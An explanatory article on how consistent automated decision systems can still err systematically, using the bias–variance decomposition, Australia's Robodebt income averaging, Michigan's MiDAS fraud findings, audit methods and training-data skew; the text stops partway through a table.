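# Detecting systematic error and bias in automated decisions that follow consistent procedures

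## Why consistent decisions can still be wrong

An automated decision is a decision about a person made entirely or largely by a computer's rule, score or recommendation. Public agencies have used them since the 1970s. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), 13 Swedish agencies made 148 million decisions in 2019, and computers handled 121 million of those with no official involved. Programmers had translated legislation into code that applied the same fixed rules to every application for, say, parental benefit. None of these systems used artificial intelligence.

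A trained model gets its rule from past cases instead. A statistical procedure takes records of people whose outcomes are known, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and identifies which characteristics went along with repayment. New applicants then receive a score. Credit scoring is a common example. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information to the lender. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The court rejected that last defence. According to the law firm Michalsons, the ruling means that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

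The newest form of automated decision-making uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions. An employer can give it a job description and a pile of CVs and have it score each candidate. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, draws on talks with more than 30 employers. It finds that many of those using automated recruitment tools of any kind probably leave some decisions entirely to software. It also credits the tools with processing large numbers of applications consistently. They often do, but a consistent process can still make the same mistake repeatedly.

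### Systematic error and noise

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots land in a tight cluster well away from the bull's-eye. This illustrates bias, or systematic error, which goes in the same direction whenever similar cases recur, so averaging over more cases does not remove it. Another team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. This illustrates noise, the unwanted scatter between decisions on identical or near-identical cases. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, the scatter is still visible, but a tight cluster in the wrong place looks exactly like one on the bull's-eye.

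The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Let *e* be the error of one decision, for instance the amount paid minus the amount due. The bias *b* is the average of *e*. Whatever is left over in a single case, *d* = *e* − *b*, averages zero by construction. Squaring *e* = *b* + *d* gives *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*², and when one averages over many decisions the middle term drops out, because *d* averages zero. The average of *d*² is the variance, so

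mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it gives noise and bias equal weight as sources of inaccuracy.

Suppose the law entitles someone to a benefit of 1,000. Process A always pays 900, while process B pays 900 or 1,100 with equal probability. A's error is always −100, so its bias is −100, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 10,000. B's errors cancel on average, so its bias is zero, but each payment is 100 away from the mean, which makes its variance 10,000 and its mean squared error the same as A's.

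Repeating a case can expose B's error but not A's. Two runs of the same case through B will give different payments half the time, and five runs will all agree only one time in sixteen, whereas A returns 900 every time. Comparing payments with the correct amount does expose A's error. Over 10,000 recipients, A's total falls 1 million short of the 10 million due, while B's will usually land within 20,000 of it. But somebody has to know that 10 million was due, and if the office computes that figure with the same faulty rule, it will find no shortfall.

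The check on totals also misses the error in a third process, C. It overpays everyone in one group by 100 and underpays everyone in a second, equally large group by 100. The average error is zero, so the total paid is correct, and every rerun gives the same answer. When applied to everybody at once, the formula counts C's whole mean squared error of 10,000 as variance, as it does for B, although C has no randomness. (This is variance across people. Noise in Kahneman's sense is scatter on the same case, and C has none.) The bias appears only when someone splits the cases by group. It is then +100 in one group and −100 in the other, with no variance in either.

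When groups differ in size, the smaller one can lose a lot before any overall figure changes much. If nine recipients in ten get 10 too much and the tenth gets 90 too little, the average error is still zero. The mean squared error is 900, less than a tenth of the figure for A, B or C.

### Why nobody notices

Disagreement often alerts an office to bad decisions. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of US asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. That gap is evidence of a serious problem even if nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. An organisation can measure such disagreement with their "noise audit", in which it gives the same realistic case to several people who do interchangeable jobs, asks each for a number, and compares the answers. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by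 about 10%, but the actual figure was about 55%.

A noise audit of process A or C would find no spread in the decisions. Informal versions of the audit also fail, because there is no colleague who would have decided differently, and a reviewer who pulls ten similar files finds that they all agree. The Swedish auditors found roughly this situation. Automation had made treatment more equal, since all cases went through the same automatic controls, but the three agencies they examined closely did little to follow up on whether fully automated decisions were correct, and so were poorly placed to detect incorrect ones.

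The differences between organisations that help reveal errors can also disappear. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona point out in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) that discrimination used to vary widely between firms. An applicant wrongly rejected by one firm might not face the same mistake at the next, and a researcher could compare the two firms' decisions. If many employers adopt language models with similar biases, the same applicants could lose out at all of them.

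A bias can even make decisions more repeatable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) audits language models that judge which of two pieces of software work is better. On test-writing tasks, a model's verdicts agreed across independent runs only about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Strong cues in wording or tone could then make its verdicts highly consistent and systematically biased. Someone who took agreement between runs as a sign of quality would have preferred the biased judgments.

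In a hiring study titled *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) ran four models seven times each over 572 unchanged CVs. One of them, an open model called Laya, gave identical scores on every run. But it did little better than guessing on a separate set of CVs already labelled as fitting or not fitting a job. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fitting CV scores higher than a randomly chosen unfitting one, was 0.520, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A qualified candidate whom Laya scores too low will get the same score every time she resubmits the same CV.

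### What consistency is worth

Consistency is still valuable. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that by eliminating noise, algorithms prevent unequal treatment as well as reducing error. This seems right, since two people with the same claim should not get different answers depending on who reviews it. Simple rules can remove noise as well as complicated ones. Kahneman's example is the Apgar score, a short checklist for newborns' health that removes nearly all the noise from physicians' assessments.

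There is also evidence that machines sometimes improve on people in both respects. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein says an algorithm outperformed judges in bail decisions because it was less biased and "not at all noisy". The strictest judges were strict with everybody, including defendants who posed little risk. If they had been strict only with the riskiest, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people. This comparison is about prediction, though, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning* that judges also weigh things other than risk. For instance, judges are reluctant to sentence younger defendants more heavily, even though younger people reoffend more often.

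The main advantage of consistency for detecting bias is that a machine's behavior doesn't change while someone tests it. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he worked on. To measure racial discrimination by employers, he and Marianne Bertrand made up résumés, faxed them in response to job advertisements, set up voicemail numbers and waited months for callbacks. To measure it in a widely used health care algorithm, he and other colleagues in effect queried the program hundreds of thousands of times about what it would do with a patient, then mapped the racial differences. The program was also easier to fix than the employers' behavior.

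Bias can be harder to detect in a noisy system than in a consistent one, as a newer study by Ul Haq and colleagues illustrates. Two of their four models were noisy. On reruns with identical input, GPT-6 Luna replaced about 30% of the five-person shortlists and GPT-6.1 Sol about 18%, while a third model, JEV, replaced under 3%. When the researchers added names or demographic details to the CVs, JEV's scores showed statistically significant shifts as small as a fraction of a point on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Luna's scores shifted by comparable amounts, but they varied about eight times as much from run to run, so none of the shifts could be distinguished from that variation.

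Fixed rules eliminate noise, as does a trained model that computes the same score from the same inputs, but language models often vary between runs on the same input. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a measurement by Song and colleagues in which a clinical agent, a language model that chooses actions in patient care, changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. The figure was 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances. If changing a patient's race alters the decision less often than running the case again does, nobody can attribute the change to race.

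I think Mullainathan's case for machines is right only if regulation preserves the data and pays auditors to examine it, a condition he sets himself. A program that answers the same question identically a hundred thousand times is easy to test, but people can detect a systematic error only if they have something independent to compare the answers with. His team showed that the health algorithm was wrong by comparing Black and white patients who were equally sick.

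### What "bias" means

Such findings are hard to discuss partly because the word "bias" has several meanings. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook gives the example of a retailer whose estimated delivery times are always a few hours too early. An estimate can be biased in this sense without anyone being prejudiced or any group suffering more than another. In everyday speech, bias is closer to a prejudice or leaning in the mind of whoever decides.

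*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) describes the two forms of discrimination that US courts recognise: disparate treatment, where a decision intentionally disadvantages a protected group, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice has discriminatory effects. Disparate impact does not require anyone to be prejudiced. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure on that idea. The measure would count hiring decisions as discriminatory if they favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, even when nobody considered group membership.

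The benefit example shows that a process can be biased in one sense but not another. Process A is statistically biased, but it underpays everyone equally. Process C has an average error of zero, but it could raise a discrimination concern. Emory and Grossman quote the International Organization for Standardization's definition of bias as a systematic difference in treatment between people or groups, under which C is biased and A is not.

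They also write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose areas by cost and efficiency. If its cost estimates were exactly right, the system would have no statistical error, but the disparity would be just as large.

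### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

Many automated decisions have no amount to be off by. They flag a person or they don't, and the truth is also yes or no, which leaves four possible outcomes. The table that counts them is called a confusion matrix. Downey, in *Predicting Crime*, gives one for 7,214 defendants with a risk score, treating scores above 4 as high risk:

| | High risk | Not high risk |
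|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 2,035 (true positives) | 1,216 (false negatives) |
| No new charge | 1,282 (false positives) | 2,681 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property in question. Here, 3,251 of the 7,214 defendants (45%) faced a new charge, and the score classified 46% as high risk. These totals are close because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, much as with process C. Checking only the totals would therefore miss that the classification was wrong for 2,498 people, more than a third.

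Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can also mislead. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts that no one will die in traffic next year. The model is perfectly consistent and almost always right, but it is useless for assessing risk.

The rows of the table depend on a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The label in Downey's data is a new charge, which is not the same as a new crime. A defendant who reoffends undetected falls in the bottom row, and if the score rated him high risk, he counts as a false positive. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider measurement error most serious in the label, because there it is certain to bias the predictions relative to what the designers meant to predict. An auditor who checks the model against the same label will not detect this error.

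To find an error like C's, the auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. The legally relevant groups are defined by protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States these include race, sex, religion and disability. The auditor fills in the four cells separately for each group, and most of the common measures of fairness are ratios between those cells.

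## Fixed rules that repeat the same mistake

A computer can make systematic errors without learning anything from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made them with a rule that was little more than simple division. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they declared. Catherine Holmes, who led a Royal Commission into the scheme, explained how it worked in an overview chapter reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

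Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had no fortnightly figures, only the total each employer reported paying someone over a stated period, which could be as long as the whole tax year. The Department of Human Services compared those totals with the income people had declared while on benefits. It sent letters telling anyone with a discrepancy to explain it online.

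People with payslips could enter their real fortnightly earnings. But if they did not reply, failed to explain the discrepancy or simply confirmed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period. It then used this average to calculate the benefit due each fortnight. If the department had paid more than that, the software recorded an overpayment, and the total of these overpayments became a debt. The department added a 10% penalty. It could collect the money by cutting current benefits, hiring debt collectors or seizing tax refunds.

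The division gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, provided the employer's dates match the dates worked. Australia's Solicitor-General eventually advised the government that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the earnings were steady and the dates were right. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by someone who prepared an expert report for the Commission, gives the example of students, whose working patterns can change halfway through a tax year because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

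### A false debt, step by step

This example uses invented benefit rules that are simpler than Australia's. Someone with no income gets 600 a fortnight. She can earn 300 without losing any of the benefit, which then falls by half of any income above 300 until it reaches zero.

Suppose she earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She reports all of this correctly, and the office pays her exactly what the rules allow. Her employer reports 26,000 for the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight.

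| Per fortnight | While working | While out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit due and paid | 0 | 600 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | 250 | 250 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | 350 |

The false debt is 350 × 13 = 4,550, and a 10% penalty brings it to 5,005. A second worker who earns 1,000 every fortnight has the same annual income, but the average matches her real earnings. She received 250 each fortnight and the recalculation also gives 250, so she gets no debt.

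By the same averaging, the first worker should have received 250 in each fortnight she worked, or 3,250 in total. A program that checks only for overpayments leaves out this amount. Even a program that credited it to her would still claim 1,300 from her.

An incorrect employment period can create a debt for somebody whose wages never vary. Take a worker who earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then leaves. If the employer reports that he worked the whole year, the software assigns him an income of 500 in every fortnight. He correctly received 600 in benefits for each fortnight without work, but someone with an income of 500 is entitled to only 500 in benefits, so he appears to owe 100 × 13 = 1,300.

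The error depends on irregular work, a characteristic that discrimination law does not usually list. An auditor who compared only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might find little or no difference.

### What the Royal Commission found

For years before Robodebt, the department had matched income records and used the discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for more specific payment information. Robodebt treated the employer's total as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it, and its designers planned to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years.

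The department had good reason to expect that most cases would be decided by averaging. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It had old addresses for many former recipients, and its own website told people to keep payslips for six months, although the scheme covered payments going back about five years. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

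Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had also warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Averaging had been legitimate in limited circumstances, such as when a recipient confirmed that her income was regular. The Commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

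In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the government could not use averaging to establish who they were or how much they owed.

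A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, has about 125,000 registered claimants, and brings the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit has since gone to the appeals court over its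 own payout.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used fixed rules to accuse claimants of fraud. Its MiDAS system, launched in October 2013, compared claimants' files with other records, such as the wages reported by employers. A discrepancy triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

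Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows intent. Claimants also described a calculation called "income spreading", which closely resembled Robodebt's. The software spread earnings over all the weeks in a quarter, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter seemed to have concealed wages in the weeks when she truthfully reported none.

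The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and reviewed the cases. Robert Charette (2018) reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the software alone had produced 40,195 findings of fraud, of which 85% were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases.) These percentages are false discovery rates, the share of fraud findings that were wrong. They don't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the agency reviewed only people it had already accused.

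In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to sue agency officials for denying them due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond before the state took their money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could also seek damages from the state itself for such violations. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

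### Why appeals are a weak detector

People with wrong debts complained. Robodebt expanded in September 2016 from about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers and social media soon filled with examples of wrong debts. That December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a cause. Ministers defended the scheme, and it continued for almost three more years.

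Appeals should have provided stronger evidence, because an independent person examined each debt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted it. Four in five of these decisions therefore went against the department. But some 433,000 people had debts raised against them, so there was only about one adverse decision per thousand people.

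Even a very high success rate on appeal is weak evidence about the decisions nobody appealed. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, 1,000 people appeal and 800 of them win. At least 800 decisions were wrong and at least 200 were right, so the overall error rate could be anything from 0.8% to 99.8%. Nobody can narrow this range without knowing how the people who appealed differ from those who didn't. Someone with a small debt may decide that an appeal is not worth the trouble, and someone who received too much has no reason to appeal. Robodebt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debt, which made it hard for recipients to recognise the mistake.

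The department also dealt with each defeat separately. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Officials found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but they did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases. They corrected individual debts and kept averaging. First-level hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, but an appeal to the next level would usually have produced a public ruling. According to Kyrou, an internal recommendation in May 2018 opposed one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

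The tribunal's decisions did not reach people who could have acted on them, either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in testimony that she had never read the tribunal's 2017 finding. The head of the Department of Social Services, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, did not hear about the adverse ones. The system changed because two recipients went to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings, which helped the applicant but avoided a ruling on everybody else's debts.

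Appeals would be more useful if agencies recorded why each decision failed and counted the reasons. Forty reversals across forty offices may look like ordinary mistakes until somebody notices that averaging caused all of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended systems for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials. Parliament went further when it replaced the tribunal in 2024, requiring the new tribunal's president to report systemic problems to ministers and agencies and to publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. Kyrou thinks these rules would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, although he concedes the department could still have avoided a decision by offering to settle.

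That may be optimistic. By early 2017 the department had legal warnings, press reports and a tribunal ruling, all pointing to the same fault. A better count of reversals would have made the problem harder to deny, but officials would still have had to act on it.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Having a person check each decision before it takes effect may not help if that person applies the same rule as the software. During Robodebt's 2015 pilot, employees handled cases manually, but if a recipient did not respond, they still raised the debt from the employer's total. The software later applied the same rule faster.

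In Michigan, 44% of the findings with human involvement were wrong, compared with 85% of the fully automated ones. This suggests that employees prevented some mistakes but does not prove it, since cases were not assigned at random and employees may have received the easier ones.

Experiments can separate the effect of a recommendation from the difficulty of the case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Someone who sees a few candidates and a plausible recommendation has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds of decisions.

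Expertise does not fully protect people from following a system's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Every physician received diagnostic suggestions from a language model, but half of them received deliberately wrong suggestions for three of the six cases. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average scores of about 73% for that group and 85% for the physicians who saw only correct suggestions. The trial was small, and it used written cases, with no patient who might have said something that contradicted the model.

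Other studies found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but an agency could still have a problem if its reviewers defer too readily to both algorithms and experts.

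The most encouraging result comes from real decisions at a US child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when a score did not fit that information.

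This difference in information probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A Robodebt reviewer with payslips could have seen that a debt was false, while one who saw only the annual total and the software's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. An agency can test its reviewers by adding recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct, as long as it intercepts the rest before they affect anyone. The ordinary override rate is much less informative, because if reviewers never override a system, they may be inattentive or the system may always be right.

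### Recomputing a random sample

When the law determines the correct answer, the most direct test is to recalculate it. An auditor draws a random sample from all decisions, including those nobody appealed, and obtains the original evidence for each one, such as payslips or an employer's payroll records. Someone who has not seen the system's answer then applies the law to that evidence. The auditor subtracts the correct amount from the system's amount and records the cause of any difference.

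The standard used to check a decision matters as much as the arithmetic. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the business rules behind Robodebt and reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. But those rules included averaging, so checking the software against them could show only that the programmers had implemented the calculation correctly, not that it gave people what the law entitled them to.

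Before the scheme began, the department had an internal analysis from 2014 that compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts calculated manually. Just over 95% of them differed, according to a summary of the Commission's findings prepared by the Attorney-General's Department and released by the foreign ministry, DFAT. Some of the differences may have been small, and the percentage doesn't show how many people owed nothing. Still, a method whose results differ from the manual calculation that often is not ready to be used to issue debts automatically.

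Grouping errors by cause separates isolated slips from faults that will recur. Robodebt had other defects besides averaging. The software sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. It also mishandled certain allowances and deleted some income that people had already declared. Each defect needs a different correction, and a single error rate would not distinguish between them.

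Suppose an auditor recomputes a random sample of 400 debts and finds 120 wrong, 90 because of averaging, 20 because of duplicated employers and 10 for unrelated reasons. Averaging therefore caused errors in 22.5% of the sampled debts. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* decisions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 27%. If the agency issued 400,000 debts, averaging probably made between 74,000 and 106,000 of them wrong. The auditor should also record whether each error increased or reduced the debt.

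A random sample of 400 decisions can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the sample has only about a 33% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one example. Auditors can supplement the sample with invented cases that test particular parts of the rule, such as a worker who is employed for exactly half the year. Once they find a fault, they can search the full database for other decisions with the same features, so a single example may be enough to find thousands.

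Missing evidence is harder to deal with because people who have lost their payslips may also have the most irregular work. Leaving them out of the audit could make the system look more accurate than it is. The auditor can ask employers or banks for records, and should report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as correct.

Outsiders can find some of these errors if they know the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Outsiders could have exposed the Robodebt error with a description of the averaging step and the payslips of one worker with irregular earnings. Auditors can't check a trained model's predictions of fraud or illness by repeating a calculation like this, so they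 need to find out whether the people it scored had in fact committed fraud or become ill, including a random control sample of people it would not have flagged.

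## How skewed training data makes a model consistently wrong

Robodebt's mistake was in a rule that people had written, so anyone who read the rule could find it. A trained model learns its rule from records, so flaws in the records can become part of the rule. The records may include too few people from some groups, contain biased decisions, measure something other than what the decision is about, or reflect where an earlier version of the model sent people to look. Adding more data of the same kind usually doesn't help, because it reduces the variance term of the mean squared error but not the bias term.

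### Too few people from one group

Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error on the training records as small as possible. If 95% of the records come from one group, that group dominates the average, so the model fits that group's pattern even when this increases its errors on other groups.

Suppose a device measures something through the skin and adds a fixed correction, which its makers estimate from volunteers. The right correction is 0 for lighter skin and −3 for darker skin, and 95 of 100 volunteers have lighter skin. The single correction with the smallest mean squared error is the average across volunteers, −0.15, so the device reads 0.15 too low on lighter skin and 2.85 too high on darker skin. A test on new volunteers in the same proportions gives a mean squared error of only 0.43, although the error for darker skin alone is 8.1.

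Recruiting 10,000 volunteers in the same proportions would give −0.15 again. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups would give −1.5, which makes everybody's reading wrong by 1.5. To remove the error, the device has to take account of skin colour or use a sensor that skin colour doesn't affect. (A model that could already tell the groups apart would benefit from a larger sample, even a lopsided one, because it would eventually include enough people with darker skin to estimate their correction.)

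Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from how much light the skin absorbs, which melanin affects. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports in *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients* that the devices often show artificially high oxygen levels in people with darker skin, which can hide their need for treatment. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, attributes the poor results in Black patients to an algorithm that developers probably trained mostly on white patients.

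The problem has been public for years, but progress is slow. In 2013 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes updated tests, but it is a non-binding draft. Some newer devices may be better. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a Philips sensor. Still, a Mass General Brigham study described in *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) found that, among breathing events defined by airflow,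 oximeter-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru linked the uneven accuracy of face recognition to training on samples with little diversity. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026, inspectors found that the algorithm police use to search stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

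Under-representation does not always do this much damage. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, but kept its members in the test data. They did this with eight pairs of groups and seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays. They then measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with the predicted property whom the model correctly identifies.

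In most comparisons the gap barely changed, even when the training data included no one from the disadvantaged group. The largest increase was for women in a census dataset about income, where the gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, but only after the researchers had removed every woman from the training data. For unmarried people in the same dataset, removing them narrowed the gap from 36 points to 29.

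A likely explanation is that the same characteristics predict the outcome in both groups in these datasets, so a model trained on one group learns most of what it could learn from the other. That is not true of light passing through skin. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest using scarce, high-quality data about small groups mainly to test models, since adding it to the training data often changes little.

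### Past decisions used as the truth

An employer that wants a model to find good employees may have no direct record of who would be good, but it can use its managers' past hiring decisions as the label. The model then learns to predict whom the managers would have hired.

Suppose managers hired 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 56% of equally qualified applicants from group B. With enough records, a model that can tell the groups apart will learn these two rates. If the employer interviews everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 60%, every qualified applicant from A gets an interview and no one from B does. The managers were biased but also inconsistent, so they still hired more than half of the qualified applicants from B. The model removes that inconsistency and turns a partial disadvantage into a complete one. Training it on another ten years of the same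 managers' decisions would only make its estimate of the 56% rate more precise.

Deleting group membership from the model's inputs may not help, because other inputs can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for it. For example, a postcode can largely reveal ethnicity. To measure how much proxies reveal, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's group from the remaining inputs and calculated its AUC (0.5 again means guessing). The AUC was 0.998, almost perfect, for predicting sex from chest X-rays, but only 0.694 for predicting race in a dataset about criminal defendants.

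Weak proxies limit the harm. If groups A and B were the same size and the employer's model could not tell them apart, it would predict 68% for every qualified applicant, and they would all get interviews.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the effect of biased labels directly. In the training data, they took some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases and relabelled them as negative, then tested the model on data they had not altered. The gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, grew as follows:

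| Dataset and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In the census data, changing a fifth of the women's positive labels did as much damage as leaving out all the women. The gap grew much less in the employment dataset, which had weak proxies (AUC 0.682). Biased labels had less and less effect as the researchers deleted the most revealing inputs one at a time.

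More data about a group could hurt that group if the labels are biased. With 20% of the labels changed, the gap was narrower in six of the eight comparisons when the model was trained without any records from the disadvantaged group. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs in only one of the six, marital status. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it also gives little reason to expect that extra records with biased labels will help.

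Medical labels often contain human judgments too. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Obermeyer and colleagues say the radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups. A model trained on their grades would learn to miss the same causes. US emergency departments decide who gets seen first based partly on a nurse's judgment of urgency and a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Doctors and nurses at one hospital listed critical conditions that they would not want to miss, and researchers looked for those conditions in the records. The existing triage method caught them much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

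### Predicting the wrong thing

Label choice bias arises when a label measures something other than what the decision is about. It can occur even when nobody has made a bad judgment or recorded anything incorrectly. In their work with health care organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues found it far more often than under-representation.

Suppose a hospital offers extra help to the patients with the greatest medical need. Its data don't measure need, so it trains a model to predict next year's cost instead. One patient gets all the care she needs. Another is just as sick but belongs to a group whose members get only 70% of the care they need, perhaps because they live far from a clinic or cannot leave work.

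| | Full access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
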